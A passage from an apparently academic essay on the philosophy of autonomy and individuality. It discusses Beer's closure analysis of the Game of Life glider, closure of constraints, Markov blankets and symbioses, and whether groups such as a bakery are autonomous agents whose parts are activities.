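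Squares at the edge of the glider have some neighbours outside it, which could be on or off. Beer and colleagues describe these squares with partial processes, which leave the outside neighbours unspecified. For example, an off square with two on neighbours inside the glider will turn on if exactly one of its outside neighbours is on, and otherwise stay off. Six of the glider's 22 squares have all their neighbours inside it, and the other 16 need partial processes. The two squares that turn on in an undisturbed step are always among those 16, which is why a single stray square can do a lot of damage.

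To build the network, Beer followed a lone glider across an empty grid and recorded which products became ingredients of which processes. He then replaced the processes at the edge with partial ones and traced what followed in different surroundings. The network has 352 processes and 5,912 links. Only 22 of the processes take place at any one time, but a glider has 16 possible configurations (two basic shapes, each of which can face four ways and be mirrored), and 16 × 22 = 352. The network thus includes everything a glider can do and survive, not only what it is doing at a given moment.

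Of the 352 processes, 32 receive links but send none. Operational closure requires a process to do both, so these 32 are not in the closed network. Beer and colleagues call them waste processes, and they play the same role as the waste heat in the simplified cell. The closed network has 320 processes and 5,608 links, according to Gaul's 2025 thesis, *Biological Organisation and Viability*, which Beer supervised.

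The waste comes from the glider's movement. In the first step shown above, 18 of the new glider's 22 squares were already in the old one, and the other four came from outside. The glider left four of its old squares behind. Two of these would have been in the new glider if different surroundings had made it move differently, so the processes there sometimes contribute. A glider leaves the other two behind in every transition it survives. Two such squares in each of 16 configurations make 32 waste processes.

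For the glider, the distinction between parts and non-parts is exact. A waste process happens right beside the glider's processes and depends on them just as they depend on one another. It is excluded only because none of them depends on it, and nobody has to judge how important the waste process is.

The result also shows that the glider's physical edge differs from the boundary of its closed network. The two waste squares lie in the layer of off squares that Beer counts as the glider's edge, but the processes there are outside the closed network. Gaul regards the networks with and without waste as equally valid descriptions, because the remaining processes imply the missing ones. But on the autonomous individuation account, the smaller network is the right one. This account is compatible with a physical edge that includes a little waste, because it does not define the boundary by a membrane.

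However, Beer's criterion for a link is easier to meet than Di Paolo and Thompson's criterion for an arrow. The off square in the middle of the starting glider has five on neighbours. If one of them were off, the square would still have four and would stay off. Di Paolo and Thompson would call that neighbour's influence a contextual effect at most, because the square stays off either way. But Beer identifies a process by its whole arrangement of ingredients, so changing any ingredient replaces the process with a different one, and every influence counts as enabling. A network drawn by Di Paolo and Thompson's test would have fewer links and might have fewer members.

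### What a glider can survive

Beer and colleagues recovered the glider's shape from the network, even though the network contains no map of the grid. Each process fixes the relative positions of nine squares, and each link limits where the next process can be. Their algorithm merges fragments that share a process until no more can be merged. It ends with 16 arrangements, one for each configuration of the glider. This shows that the network preserves the glider's spatial boundary, but it isn't independent evidence for where that boundary is, because the processes came from gliders whose edge Beer had already specified.

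The links between these arrangements show which ones can turn into which others, and in what surroundings. The surroundings that a glider can survive fall into six classes, and those in the same class have the same effect. Gaul's analysis assigns four of the classes to one basic shape and two to the other, which gives 48 possible transitions. One class for each shape has the same effect as an empty grid, and the others can turn the glider or shift it. *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* had already divided disturbances into destructive and non-destructive ones and mapped the glider's response to each non-destructive one. The map derived from the network is identical to the one Beer had found by trying every disturbance, which is good evidence that the network includes everything that matters to the glider's behaviour.

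The map does not show which disturbances a glider will meet, because the glider also changes its surroundings. In *Bittorio revisited*, Beer (2019) mapped both the glider and its surroundings for small enough grids and derived every possible glider life from how they constrain each other.

Finally, Beer and colleagues counted the arrangements in which a glider survives. They had to consider the glider's 22 squares, the 24 squares immediately around it, and another 32 around those. The outer ring matters because the glider moves onto some squares of the inner ring, and whether those squares end up on or off depends partly on the outer ring. Each of these 78 squares can be on or off, which gives 2^78 combinations.

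| Arrangement of the 78 squares | Number |
|---|---|
| A glider in the centre that survives the next step | 183,360,743,800,832 |
| A glider in the centre that perishes at the next step | 143,876,619,822,432,256 |
| No glider in the centre | 302,231,310,843,676,727,443,456 |

The first two rows add up to 144,059,980,566,233,088 arrangements that contain a glider. The glider survives in those counted in the first row, which are about 0.13% of the total, or one in 786.

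This figure measures the share of possible surroundings that a glider could survive, and for this purpose the exact classification matters more than the percentage. The percentage is not gliders' survival rate, because it gives every arrangement equal weight. On average, half of the surrounding squares in these arrangements are on, which is far more crowded than a typical grid that has settled down. A glider alone on an empty grid survives every step.

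### Does dependence on the surroundings blur the edge?

The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby described survival in terms of essential variables, such as body temperature, that must stay within certain limits for an organism to live. Modellers usually choose a fixed list of these variables in advance. Beer and colleagues found that the glider's list changes from one transition to the next and includes squares in the environment.

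The glider's boundary is definite even though some of the squares that determine whether it survives are outside it. The squares in the outer ring are outside because no process in the glider sustains them. A cell's nutrient supply is outside the cell for the same reason.

The exchange of squares is a more serious complication. In the first step of the sequence, processes outside the glider determine the state of four of the next glider's 22 squares, so the glider never produces the whole of itself. Neither does a cell that takes in sugar and builds it into its walls. The closed network can still have definite members if we consider which kinds of processes support one another over the whole range of transitions. A single step shows only some of this support, because many of the links belong to other transitions.

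Di Paolo described adaptivity, the ability to detect and counter threats, as telling whether one is approaching the limits of survival. Beer and colleagues also conclude that a glider may be unable to tell this. The outer ring cannot affect it within a single step, so it may register no difference between a situation it will survive and one in which it will perish. This is a good reason not to assume that a system has access to its own limits, but it does not count for much against adaptivity itself. Beer and colleagues accept that an organism can do well by responding to a substitute for those limits. A bacterium, for example, can follow a trail of sugar without detecting how close it is to starvation.

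### Three kinds of fragility

A glider also helps to separate different meanings of "precarious". Beer and Di Paolo distinguish systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility by asking which features of a system are hardwired, meaning that the system's definition guarantees them, and which emerge from something else and therefore need upkeep.

Systemic fragility concerns the whole individual. A glider is systemically fragile because it is only a pattern of squares and can dissolve into squares that no longer form a glider. A character in a video game, by contrast, remains a single object because the program stores it as one, and it dies only when the program marks it as dead.

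Processual fragility concerns the processes that make up the individual. An on square with no on neighbours turns off at the next step, so an on square depends on others to stay on. Off squares are harder to classify. In an undisturbed step, 15 of the glider's 22 squares are off and stay off, as they would have without the glider. If the process is just that a square stays off, it would continue without the network, so most of the glider's "membrane" fails the test of precariousness. If the process includes the particular arrangement of neighbours, as in Beer's scheme, it ends when the glider does. The company's night guard raised the same difficulty, and a complete description of the glider does not remove it.

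Thermodynamic fragility concerns a living cell's need to keep taking in energy. Nothing on Conway's grid needs energy, since the rule applies at every step without it. A two-by-two block is therefore fragile only in the first two ways. Its on squares depend on one another, since each would turn off alone, and a stray on square nearby can break the block up, but the block does no work to stay as it is.

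Upkeep plays a more visible role in some newer simulations. In growing neural cellular automata, each square follows a small trained neural network, and together the squares grow a pattern and repair it after damage. *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance* finds that these patterns keep making tiny adjustments at rest, and that suppressing the adjustments makes recovery worse. The paper calls this an empirical analogue of precariousness. The analogy is loose because the process only works less well, whereas precariousness in Di Paolo and Thompson's sense requires it to stop.

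### Larger and continuous grids

The method might work only for the glider, so Gaul extended it to a family of grids called Larger than Life. A square in these grids can respond to neighbours several squares away, and the Game of Life has the shortest reach in the family. With a reach of five squares, each three-by-three arrangement becomes an eleven-by-eleven one. One moving pattern on such a grid has 1,539 processes and 137,323 links, and 53 of the processes are waste. So the method still separates the closed network from its waste when the network is far too large to check by eye.

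Gaul also worked backwards from patterns to the rules that allow them. He found that the Game of Life's rule is the only one in the family that supports its glider, while a two-by-two block can exist under many rules. We can think of the rule as an environmental condition, something like temperature, with the block able to survive a much wider range than the glider.

As the reach grows and the squares shrink, these grids approach a continuous plane, and the limiting system is called RealLife. In RealLife the list of processes is infinite, so Gaul replaced the network with a graphon, a function that specifies the link, if any, between each pair of processes. On a grid with a reach of r squares, the block has (r + 1)² on squares and, including its boundary layer, (3r + 1)² squares in total. So 4 of 16 squares are on when r is 1, and 16 of 100 when r is 3. As r increases, this share approaches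 one ninth, the same as the on region's share of the continuous block.

This agreement, together with numerical comparisons, is evidence that the networks converge on the graphon, but it is not a proof. Mathematicians have proved that blocks exist in RealLife, but not that blinkers or moving patterns do. Gaul's network also lacks enough information to recover the whole outer edge of some blinkers, even though they depend on having it. He can fill in the missing squares by hand, since he knows they must be off. The gap comes from how he labels links to make the continuous version work, so it is a problem with this formalism rather than with closure in general.

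### What the model takes for granted

Gaul accepts that it is partly arbitrary which configurations count as the same individual. On one of the larger grids, a disturbance can give a block two extra "on" squares, which turn off at the next step if nothing else interferes. An observer could say that the block survived in an altered form or that it perished and a new one formed. Beer and colleagues face the same choice over a glider that loses its organisation and immediately regains it. They count any disruption as the end, and they acknowledge that a more lenient criterion would change the boundary between survival and death. Conway's rule does not settle these choices, though it determines the links once someone has made them.

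The grid's physics is a larger assumption. The squares would keep updating if every glider disappeared, so Di Paolo and Thompson's objection to treating a model of autonomy as autonomous applies here, as it did to the simulated ring of 1974. Maturana was stricter and, as Gaul notes, thought autopoiesis was possible only among molecules.

The glider still shows that the definition of closure can be applied exactly, at least where someone has already specified the basic processes. McShaffrey and colleagues say it is unclear how finely to divide a living cell's processes or which of them are fundamental. Even gene expression may not be, because neutrophils, a kind of white blood cell, can remain active for a while after expelling their DNA to trap microbes.

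## Does a closed network have one definite edge?

In Conway's Game of Life, Beer could treat what happens to one square in one step as a single process. Biologists studying a cow have no such unit, and they have to decide what counts as one process, how long to watch and which other organisms to include. Each decision might move the edge of the closed network.

### The same cell on a coarser map

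Di Paolo and Thompson reply that the scientist chooses which processes to map, but not how they depend on one another. They add that she must observe at the right level, since she would miss a cell's closure if she ignored its membrane. We can test this reply by redrawing the simplified cell with fewer and broader processes and checking whether the same things stay inside.

Merging processes is sometimes harmless. If the scientist treats the reactions (R) and the production of repair components (C) as one process called metabolism, the loop of three becomes a loop of two, in which metabolism and the membrane's containment (M) enable each other. Nutrients and waste heat stay outside. If she merges all three, the loop disappears, because a single process has no other process in the network to support it. She hasn't drawn a false network, but she has overlooked a closed one, as Di Paolo and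 Thompson warn she might.

Mergers across the edge do more damage. If she combines the nutrient supply (N) and the release of waste heat (H) as "exchange with the surroundings", the new map shows a closed loop between exchange and the reactions. This is because the supply enables the reactions, and the reactions enable the release of heat. But the reactions do nothing to maintain the nutrient supply. Any one-way chain of dependence can be turned into a loop like this by combining its first and last links under one name.

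The scientist can prevent this mistake by drawing an arrow to a broad process only if the whole process stops. Stopping the reactions ends the heat but not the nutrient supply, so the arrow back to "exchange" disappears. Some waste can still enter the loop under this rule. If she groups the heat and the reactions that produce it under one label, the heat is included because both stop when the membrane fails. She can discover this by testing them separately.

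So a finer map can correct a coarser one, which supports Di Paolo and Thompson's claim that the dependence is there to be found. But their reply is incomplete because they don't say how fine a map has to be or how to recognise the right level of detail. *A Matter of Time* (2026), a paper on the theory of agency, treats every claim of closure as a hypothesis about a stated target. It recommends replacing a yes-or-no verdict with a profile of the evidence, including whether the system can regenerate a supposed part and how far the experimenter or a host supplies it. This is good laboratory practice, but there may still be a fact about what belongs to the cell that the evidence only partly reveals.

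### Webs, microbes and pollinators

Di Paolo and Thompson also allow that a closed network may turn out to be larger than the scientist first thought. They present this as an ordinary discovery, but it raises the harder objection that the network may extend well beyond an animal's skin if its surroundings both support the animal and depend on it.

A spider's metabolism produces the silk for its web, and the web catches the insects that keep the metabolism going. Many orb-weaving spiders rebuild their webs every day, and an abandoned web soon falls apart. The web's capture of insects therefore forms a closed network with the spider's other processes, and it is also precarious. A badger and its burrow also support each other, but the burrow is less clearly precarious because it may stay open for years after the badger leaves.

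Microbes in the gut are a stronger case. A cow cannot live on grass without the microbes that ferment it in the rumen, a large stomach chamber, and the microbes depend on the cow for warmth and chewed food. Such dependence can vary with circumstances. Laboratories keep germ-free mice alive on sterile food with added vitamins, so some of a mouse's microbes enable its survival on one diet but only influence it on another.

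Pollinators are not part of a cherry tree's closed network. Without bees, the tree bears little or no fruit, but it can live for decades. Its blossoms help to feed the bees, but the bees do not sustain the processes that keep the tree alive. Over centuries, whole populations of cherry trees and pollinators may well form a closed network, because the trees have to reproduce for their population to last. That network of populations would not make any bee part of any tree.

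Some theorists accept that an organism extends into its surroundings. In *The necessity of extended autopoiesis*, Virgo (2019) identifies the organism with its network, which reaches beyond its physical body. On this view, the body is a biological solution to the problem of keeping the organism distinct. A spider's outer covering, for example, helps keep it separate from other spiders but doesn't mark where the spider ends.

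*Are living beings extended autopoietic systems?* (Villalobos and Razeto-Barry, 2020) argues that this conclusion misinterprets autopoiesis, and proposes that living beings are autopoietic bodies. *Living beings as autopoietic bodies* (Villalobos, 2019) defines a body as a system whose own structure stops its components from scattering, given the conditions around it. A membrane can do this, but so can cohesion between molecules or gravity. An autopoietic system is a network of chemical reactions that produces its own components. A self-sustaining set of reactions that drifts apart is not a living being because it is not a body. A hurricane is not one either, because it consists of flows of air and water rather than chemical production.

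Villalobos uses the second requirement to limit how far an organism can extend. If a person's insulin device relies on a smartphone, part of the control of blood sugar takes place outside the body. But the phone adds no chemical reactions to the network that produces the person's components, so the living being does not extend to include it. The web is likewise outside the spider, because it catches prey mechanically. The rumen microbes are harder to exclude, because the cow needs the chemical reactions they carry out inside it.

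In *Putting Autopoietic Bodies Under Pressure*, Stapleton (2019) objects that a body's resistance to scattering depends on its surroundings. A human body holds together at the air pressure in which humans evolved, but would not at a sufficiently different pressure. She asks why, if outside conditions may contribute, the Earth's gravity shouldn't make a body of Gaia, the supposed single system formed by the planet and its life. Villalobos answers that no system holds together without suitable conditions, and that a body's own structure need only be necessary, not sufficient. This answers the point about air pressure but does not exclude Gaia, because Villalobos counts stars as bodies, and the Earth's gravity belongs to the Earth as much as a star's gravity belongs to the star. Gaia's status then depends on whether the planet's life forms one self-producing chemical network.

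Villalobos intends the body requirement to distinguish living beings from everything else, which is a different task from identifying agents. In his example, a brain kept alive in a vat controls a distant body by radio. He counts the brain with its vat as one living being and the distant body as another, but allows that the brain and the distant body may form a single sensorimotor system. If that system walked across a room, it would be the natural candidate for the agent, even though it isn't one living body.

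If hunting is part of the fox, a defender of closure can readily accept that catching prey with a web is part of the spider. The flies remain outside because the spider does nothing to keep flies breeding. *The problem of functional boundaries in prebiotic and inter-biological systems* (Bich, 2019) makes a related point about self-sufficiency. Before cells existed, an early network of reactions might have depended on tiny pores in rock to keep its chemicals together. The pores would still have been outside the network because the reactions did not produce them. The cow's microbes raise a further difficulty because they are organisms themselves.

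### Individuals inside individuals

Enactive philosophers have found closed networks at many scales. According to Villalobos and Ward's *Living Systems* (2015), the examples include single cells, multicellular organisms, nervous systems, immune systems, microbial colonies and ecosystems. If each of these networks counted as an individual, a cow would contain trillions of individuals and belong to several larger ones.

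One way to give a closed network a single edge is to count only the largest set of processes that all support one another. Montévil and Mossio (2015) use a similar rule in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*. A heart and lungs depend on each other, but they do not count as a separate closed system because they belong to the larger one that makes up the animal.

Strangely, this rule can make a cow's skin cell a separate individual living off the cow. A cow dies without its skin, but losing one skin cell stops nothing in the cow, while that cell cannot go on without the cow. If a scientist maps the cell's reactions alongside the cow's organs, the arrows lead from the cow to the cell and never back, as they led from the tree to its mistletoe. The same is true of every other skin cell when she tests it alone, although together the cells are the skin. If she instead draws an arrow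 from each cell as one of many alternative supports, all the cells belong to the cow's network and none is an individual. Neither map can show a skin cell as both a living thing and part of a cow.

Montévil and Mossio avoid this by separating levels. The animal depends on tissues and organs, whose effects come from many cells acting together. One cell contributes almost nothing to them, and no single cell has the shape of a blood vessel. The processes that keep a cell going can therefore form one closed system, nested inside another formed by the organs. This also makes Di Paolo and Thompson's phrase "the right level" somewhat more specific. A map of what sustains the cow should include its skin, and a map of what sustains a skin cell should include the cell's membrane.

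Montévil and Mossio's division into levels depends on how an animal is built and may fail for some of its parts. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, for example, destroying a single nerve cell that drives swallowing can starve a young animal, so the worm depends on that cell as the cow depends on a whole tissue. Montévil and Mossio say only that individual cells do not usually have this kind of effect.

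A theory of agents can allow one agent to be nested inside another. A white blood cell that pursues a bacterium is doing something by itself, and so is the cow that carries the cell to a pond. We can count both as agents without contradiction because they perform different actions. Counting both would be contradictory only if every process had to belong to a single agent. With nested agents, though, the question "Where does the agent end?" has no answer until we know which agent we are asking about.

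### Closure of constraints

Montévil and Mossio propose a more selective form of closure. They think earlier theories left it unclear how a living thing can be closed when energy and matter constantly pass through it, and how its closure differs from any other natural cycle. They therefore distinguish processes, in which things change or get used up, from constraints, which direct processes without being changed by them. Only the constraints have to form a closed set.

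They define a constraint relative to a timescale, which they write as τ. Suppose A turns into B. Something, C, is a constraint on this process at τ if it meets two conditions:

1. Over τ, the change from A to B happens differently under C's influence.
2. Over τ, the process leaves unchanged the features of C that make this difference.

Blood vessels constrain the transport of oxygen. They carry it close to every cell, whereas without them it would only diffuse, and their structure stays the same during the journey from lungs to tissue. Over months, however, vessels grow and change. An enzyme shows even more clearly that being a constraint depends on the timescale. It changes briefly when it binds to the molecules it acts on, returns to its original form by the end of the reaction it speeds up, and eventually decays, so it counts as a constraint only over the time the reaction takes.

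Constraints decay, so something has to replace or repair them. One constraint depends on another if the second directs a process that produces the features the first needs for its role. Enzymes, for example, depend on ribosomes, which direct the assembly of proteins without being used up by it. Dependence is direct when the supporting constraint acts on the last step in producing the feature. A set of constraints is closed if each member depends directly on another member and at least one other member depends on it, directly or indirectly.

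Montévil and Mossio add that the set must not split into two closed sets. Taken literally, this would exclude an organism if its parts could be sorted into two groups that each formed a closed loop, even if the groups depended on each other. They presumably don't intend this, since they point out that organisms contain many closed subsets. They want to avoid counting two independent systems as one. Requiring every member to support every other, at least indirectly, would do that better.

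This form of closure excludes some cycles that ordinary closure lets in. In the water cycle, clouds become rain and rain becomes rivers, but none of them constrains how the others change while staying the same itself. This form also depends less on how finely a system is described. A biologist can describe a blood vessel as a smooth tube or as thousands of cells, and it is the same constraint on the flow of oxygen either way. The timescale does matter, but the process itself sets it, as with the time blood takes to go round the body. A full description of a mammal has to cover many timescales, from nerve impulses lasting a fraction of a second to the upkeep of bone over much of its life.

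Brown and Vittadello point out that constraints are processes when we watch them for long enough. They therefore regard closure of constraints as a special case of closure of processes. If they are right, a defender of the autonomous individuation account could adopt closure of constraints and still hold that processes sustain one another.

Bich uses constraints to classify relationships between organisms. When a host and the microbes living in its cells only exchange nutrients, their boundaries stay where they were. When they control processes inside each other, they form a more integrated system. Bacteria in a biofilm, for instance, can pass one another enzymes that direct reactions in the receiving cell. Another example is the crustacean *Cymothoa exigua*, which destroys a fish's tongue, attaches itself to the stump and takes over the tongue's function.

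In Bich's view, nests, dams and webs belong to neither group because the animals that build them control only external conditions. This matches common sense but doesn't clearly follow from Montévil and Mossio's definition. The spider's silk-spinning organs directly shape the web, and the rest of the spider depends indirectly on the web, as it does on the fangs. Read literally, the definition puts the web inside the closed set. Calling the web "external" assumes we already know where the spider ends, which the definition was supposed to determine.

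Montévil and Mossio recognise that mutual dependence between organisms creates a problem. If two organisms directly depend on each other, the largest closed system contains both, and by Montévil and Mossio's rule neither is closed by itself. They respond with a measure called the tendency to closure, which is based on counting the dependencies inside a volume as it grows from a small region within one organism. The number added by each small increase in volume rises as the volume takes in the first organism, falls sharply beyond its edge, and rises again at the second. Dependencies that the two share may appear separately, at a larger spatial scale.

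The measure gives two organisms separate edges even when they cannot live apart. It also makes closure a matter of degree, so a film of bacteria is probably less closed than one bacterium. However, the biologist needs some idea of where the organisms are before choosing the first volume, and the method works only if each organism's dependencies are packed together in space.

### Markov blankets

Another criterion, the Markov blanket, comes from statistics. Supporters of the free energy principle, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, use it to separate a thing that persists from its surroundings, and they describe the thing as if it were predicting those surroundings.

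Let μ stand for the internal states of a system, η for the external states and b for the states between them. As *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes* (2021) defines it, b is a Markov blanket if the internal and external states are independent once we know b:

p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) p(η | b)

If you already know the state of the blanket, learning about the inside tells you nothing more about the outside. The two sides can still influence each other, provided the blanket's states account for any connection between them. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) applies this to a single cell. The cell's contents are the internal states. The blanket consists of the membrane, through which the surroundings affect the cell, and the protein filaments beneath it, through which the cell affects its surroundings.

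A Markov blanket looks like a precise version of the boundary that enactive philosophers describe, and some supporters of the free energy principle have equated the two. Enactive philosophers object that a blanket is not the same as self-distinction. Conditional independence between variables can hold without anything producing or repairing the blanket, whereas a closed network has to keep remaking itself, including any membrane it has.

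A cell can also maintain itself without a complete Markov blanket. Ionising radiation can pass through the membrane and damage DNA directly, so the cell's inside is not independent of its outside given the state of the membrane. If the cell repairs the damage, it continues to produce itself and its network stays closed.

Supporters disagree about how much a blanket is supposed to establish. *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?* (2020) describes it as a set of variables we use to "stipulatively individuate" a system. That would make it a line an observer draws, like the one around the desk. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (Seth, Korbak and Tschantz, 2022) discusses a distinction between "Pearl blankets", which are statistical tools, and "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real boundaries. It defends blankets as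 useful parts of a model and suggests adding self-producing processes when the boundary is biological. But if self-production has to be added, the blanket alone doesn't explain what makes the boundary the organism's own.

Whether organisms have such blankets is also in doubt. The theory often assumes that if the inside and outside have no direct physical connection, they are independent given whatever lies between them. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) questions this assumption for systems that are out of equilibrium, as all living things are. The assumption could fail if, for example, a past disturbance left traces both inside and outside a cell after the membrane had returned to normal. The membrane's present state would then no longer explain why the two sides are correlated.

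*Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* (2026) tested the idea in a simulation of spots that form in a mixture of reacting chemicals, grow and divide. The spots failed the strict independence test with their proposed blankets. A band 24 pixels wide did separate inside from outside statistically, but a band only 16 pixels wide did the same for disks of equal size placed in the gaps between spots, where there was no individual. Most of the separation therefore came from influence fading with distance in the mixture. The spots are much simpler than cells, but a test that draws a boundary around an empty region can't be used to identify individuals.

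### One plant and one fungus

In *Agential Autonomy and Biological Individuality* (2023), Fulda reverses the usual order of explanation by defining biological individuals in terms of agency. They are all and only those agents that are strongly autonomous from other agents. An agent is a goal-directed system that can adjust what it does in response to the opportunities its conditions offer. To count the individuals in a colony or a symbiosis, we first identify the agents and then ask how far each depends on the others as an agent. Fulda distinguishes this from causal dependence, so two organisms may need each other to survive and still be two individuals.

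Fulda's proposal is a promising way to count organisms, but it can't supply the individuality criterion for agency. That criterion is supposed to help us decide what is an agent, and the proposal requires us to know that already. It could avoid this circularity only if we could recognise goal-directed activity before knowing which system it belonged to.

Clover with a mycorrhizal fungus in its roots shows how far the criteria differ. The plant gives the fungus carbon, and the fungus gives the plant nutrients such as phosphate. According to Bich, both partners also control the surface inside the root cells where the exchange takes place. Suppose this clover grows in soil so poor that it would die without the fungus, but could live alone in fertilised soil. The fungus needs the clover in either soil.

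| Criterion | Number of individuals | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Closure of processes, with precariousness | One in poor soil, two in fertilised soil | Whether the clover's processes would stop without the fungus |
| Closure of constraints | Two, which also form a wider closed system | Whether each partner controls processes inside the other |
| Markov blanket | No single answer | Which variables the modeller separates |
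| Fulda's criterion | Probably two | Whether either partner depends on the other as an agent |

In the first row, a farmer could turn one individual into two by spreading fertiliser, because the fertiliser changes what the clover needs. This may seem absurd, but for each kind of soil there is still a fact about which processes support one another, however we describe the plants. The account does have to give up the idea that an organism's edge depends only on what is inside it.

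Closure of constraints gives a more natural description, since the clover and the fungus each remain closed whatever the soil and can also form a larger system together. Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, similarly allow that symbioses and even ecosystems might be closed. The autonomous individuation account can accept this result if it gives up the rule that only the largest closed network counts. It would then recognise three overlapping individuals in the poor soil: the clover, the fungus and the pair. Whether the pair is also an agent would depend on the other two criteria, and therefore on whether the clover and fungus together do anything that has a goal or norm of its own.

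## What the parts of an autonomous group are: persons, roles or activities

It is hard to say how many individuals even two organisms, a clover plant and its fungus, form. A company can involve thousands of people, any of whom may leave. If a company is autonomous, the definition of autonomy appears to exclude these people from its parts, although they seem the obvious candidates.

### The argument for autonomous groups

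Barandiaran and colleagues' definition of agency leaves room for groups without saying much about them. Lewis-Martin (2023), in *The Halls Have Eyes*, builds on the enactive theory to explain how businesses, political parties, charities and universities can be agents. His argument for extending the autonomous individuation account to groups has four premises:

1. An agent must be an individual, distinct from its environment and from other systems.
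2. An agent's individuality must be its own doing, because it is an agent whether or not anyone regards it as one.
3. Autonomy explains how a system makes itself an individual, since its processes keep one another going and would otherwise run down.
4. Some groups are autonomous.

If these premises are true, some groups are individuals of the kind an agent must be. They may still not be agents, because an agent must also be the source of what it does and have goals or norms of its own.

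The argument depends mostly on the claim that some groups are autonomous. The other three premises apply to bacteria as well as businesses, and a philosopher could accept them all while denying that any group is autonomous. The definition of autonomy allows for autonomous groups but doesn't show that any exist.

The argument can also be used to show that a couple or a reading group is not an agent. The second and third premises matter more for this purpose, and the third has to be stronger than it looks. Autonomy must be the only way for a system to make itself an individual. Otherwise, a group could lack autonomy and still be an individual.

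A bakery looks like a good candidate for an autonomous group. Baking provides bread to sell, and selling brings in money for flour and wages, which keep the baking going. If any of these activities stops for long, the others stop too, much as in the simplified cell. But this loop is made up of people's activities and does not include the people themselves.

### Members who can live without the group

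Suppose Ann bakes the bread. Her heart would keep beating and her stomach would keep digesting food if the bakery closed. She would lose her wages, but she could find another job or live on her savings. The bakery therefore has a contextual effect on Ann's life but does not enable it. Her life does enable the baking, at least until someone replaces her. She is like a cell's nutrient supply, which the cell needs but does not sustain. By Di Paolo and Thompson's test, Ann is outside the bakery, along with the wheat fields.

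The result depends on Ann having other ways to support herself. If the bakery were the only employer in an isolated town and she had no savings, her life might depend on it, and she would come closer to being one of its parts. It would be strange if being too poor to leave a company made someone part of it.

Unlike Ann's life, a honeybee's can pass the test, because a worker bee does not live long apart from its colony. Stapleton and Froese also mention the bee that dies defending its colony by stinging an intruder. Few human groups are like this, although the crew of a submerged submarine might qualify, since they would soon die if the work of running it stopped.

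*I Act Therefore I Live?* (Tomczyk, 2024) discusses a related objection from John Mingers, a critic of attempts to apply autopoiesis to society. Mingers points out that a group does not produce its members, who result from other biological processes, and that members can leave when they like and belong to several groups at once. The point about production matters less for autonomy than for autopoiesis, since an autonomous system need not make its own components, but the other two points still apply.

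Membership in more than one group is a particular problem for closure. Suppose Ann also sings in a choir and, for the sake of argument, that her life and each group support each other. Each of the bakery's processes would then support the choir's through her, and vice versa. On the stronger reading of closure, which requires every process in a network to support every other, at least indirectly, the bakery and the choir would be a single individual. Treating whole persons as parts would therefore merge any two groups that shared an indispensable member.

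### Activities and roles

These problems largely disappear if the group's parts are activities. Ann's baking belongs to the bakery and her singing belongs to the choir. Her life supports both groups but is sustained by neither, so it does not connect them in a loop. If the bakery closes, Ann survives but her baking there stops, which is all that precariousness requires. Some cases remain difficult. For example, if a hospital and a university jointly employ a doctor to teach students on the wards, the same hour of work may support both institutions.

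Roles are less suitable as parts. A role such as head baker is a standing arrangement about what somebody should do, and it can exist while the post is vacant, so a bakery could have all its roles and still bake no bread. But roles help to explain why an activity counts as the same one when different people perform it. When Ann retires and Ben takes over, the baking continues because he does the same job. Tuomela likewise calls members position-holders, whose places other people can take.

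Lewis-Martin calls members the material that makes up much of the group, and he also says that they matter to it because they perform many of its necessary processes. These descriptions are compatible if people are necessary to a company but replaceable, roughly as atoms are to a fox. The comparison has limits because people, unlike atoms, can choose to leave.

On this version of the account, Ann belongs to the bakery because some of what she does is part of it. That can't be the full explanation of membership, because she is still the bakery's baker when she is on holiday and doing nothing for it. Membership seems to depend on holding a role, whereas the bakery's boundary depends on which activities support one another, so a list of its members would not be a list of its parts.

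In *Constituted Group Agents*, Berrutti Bartesaghi (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. She accepts that a group agent must be a material thing, because its actions have to originate somewhere, but she denies that its members are parts of it. A part of a part is usually understood to be a part of the whole, so if Ann were part of the bakery, her liver would be too. She proposes that members instead constitute the group. Philosophers often use "constitution" for the relation between a statue and its bronze. The activity version also excludes Ann's liver, since nothing in the bakery keeps the liver working, and adding the idea of constitution to that version could explain how Ann herself belongs to the group.

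### What strikes and successions show

A strike is almost an experiment in separating persons from activities, because it stops the activities and leaves the people in place. The strikers stay alive, perhaps on savings or union funds, and usually remain employees, but orders go unfilled and the company starts to run down. Lewis-Martin uses strikes to argue that a group normally constrains its members. Even if the strikers are only resisting their managers, the strike shows that the company depends on their work.

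Lewis-Martin takes the death of Steve Jobs as a sign that Apple was not bound to any one person. He thinks Apple stayed fundamentally the same because Jobs had only served a particular function in its structure. This fits the activity version well, but it is a weak test because Jobs had resigned as chief executive six weeks before he died, and Tim Cook was already doing the job. To learn whether Apple depended on the activity, we would need to know what would have happened if nobody had taken over.

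The example is also consistent with Jobs having had an enormous influence on Apple. The company was in serious financial trouble when he returned in 1997 after more than a decade away, and it later became one of the most valuable in the world. Even if he was responsible for much of that change, his influence may have been only a contextual effect.

### Customers also do things

Treating activities rather than persons as the parts creates a new problem about where the bakery ends. Buying bread there provides the money for baking it, and the baking enables people to buy it. If the bakery closes, its customers will live, but they will no longer buy bread there. Buying therefore seems to belong to the closed network for the same reasons as baking, yet Lewis-Martin holds that customers are not parts of a business, even though it needs them.

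Precariousness does not distinguish Ann's baking from the customers' buying if we describe both at the same level of detail. Baking for this bakery and buying from it both depend on the bakery, so both are precarious. Baking in general and buying bread in general are not, because Ann could bake elsewhere and the customers could buy elsewhere. Acting for their own ends does not set the customers apart either, because Ann may be there only for the wages.

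Roles could separate Ann from a customer. Ann has agreed to do certain work under the bakery's rules, while a customer can walk past without breaking any agreement. This matches ordinary judgments about who works for a business, but the boundary would then depend on agreements and rules rather than on closure alone. The problem also arises in shops with self-service checkouts, where customers scan their own goods, which used to be part of an employee's role.

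The defender could instead accept that buying is part of the bakery, as catching prey in a web may be part of the spider, and deny that the buyers are. This is consistent, since the bakers are not parts either. But the account would then no longer explain how staff differ from customers, which is one of the main things people want to know about a business's boundary.

### Whether living members make a group autonomous

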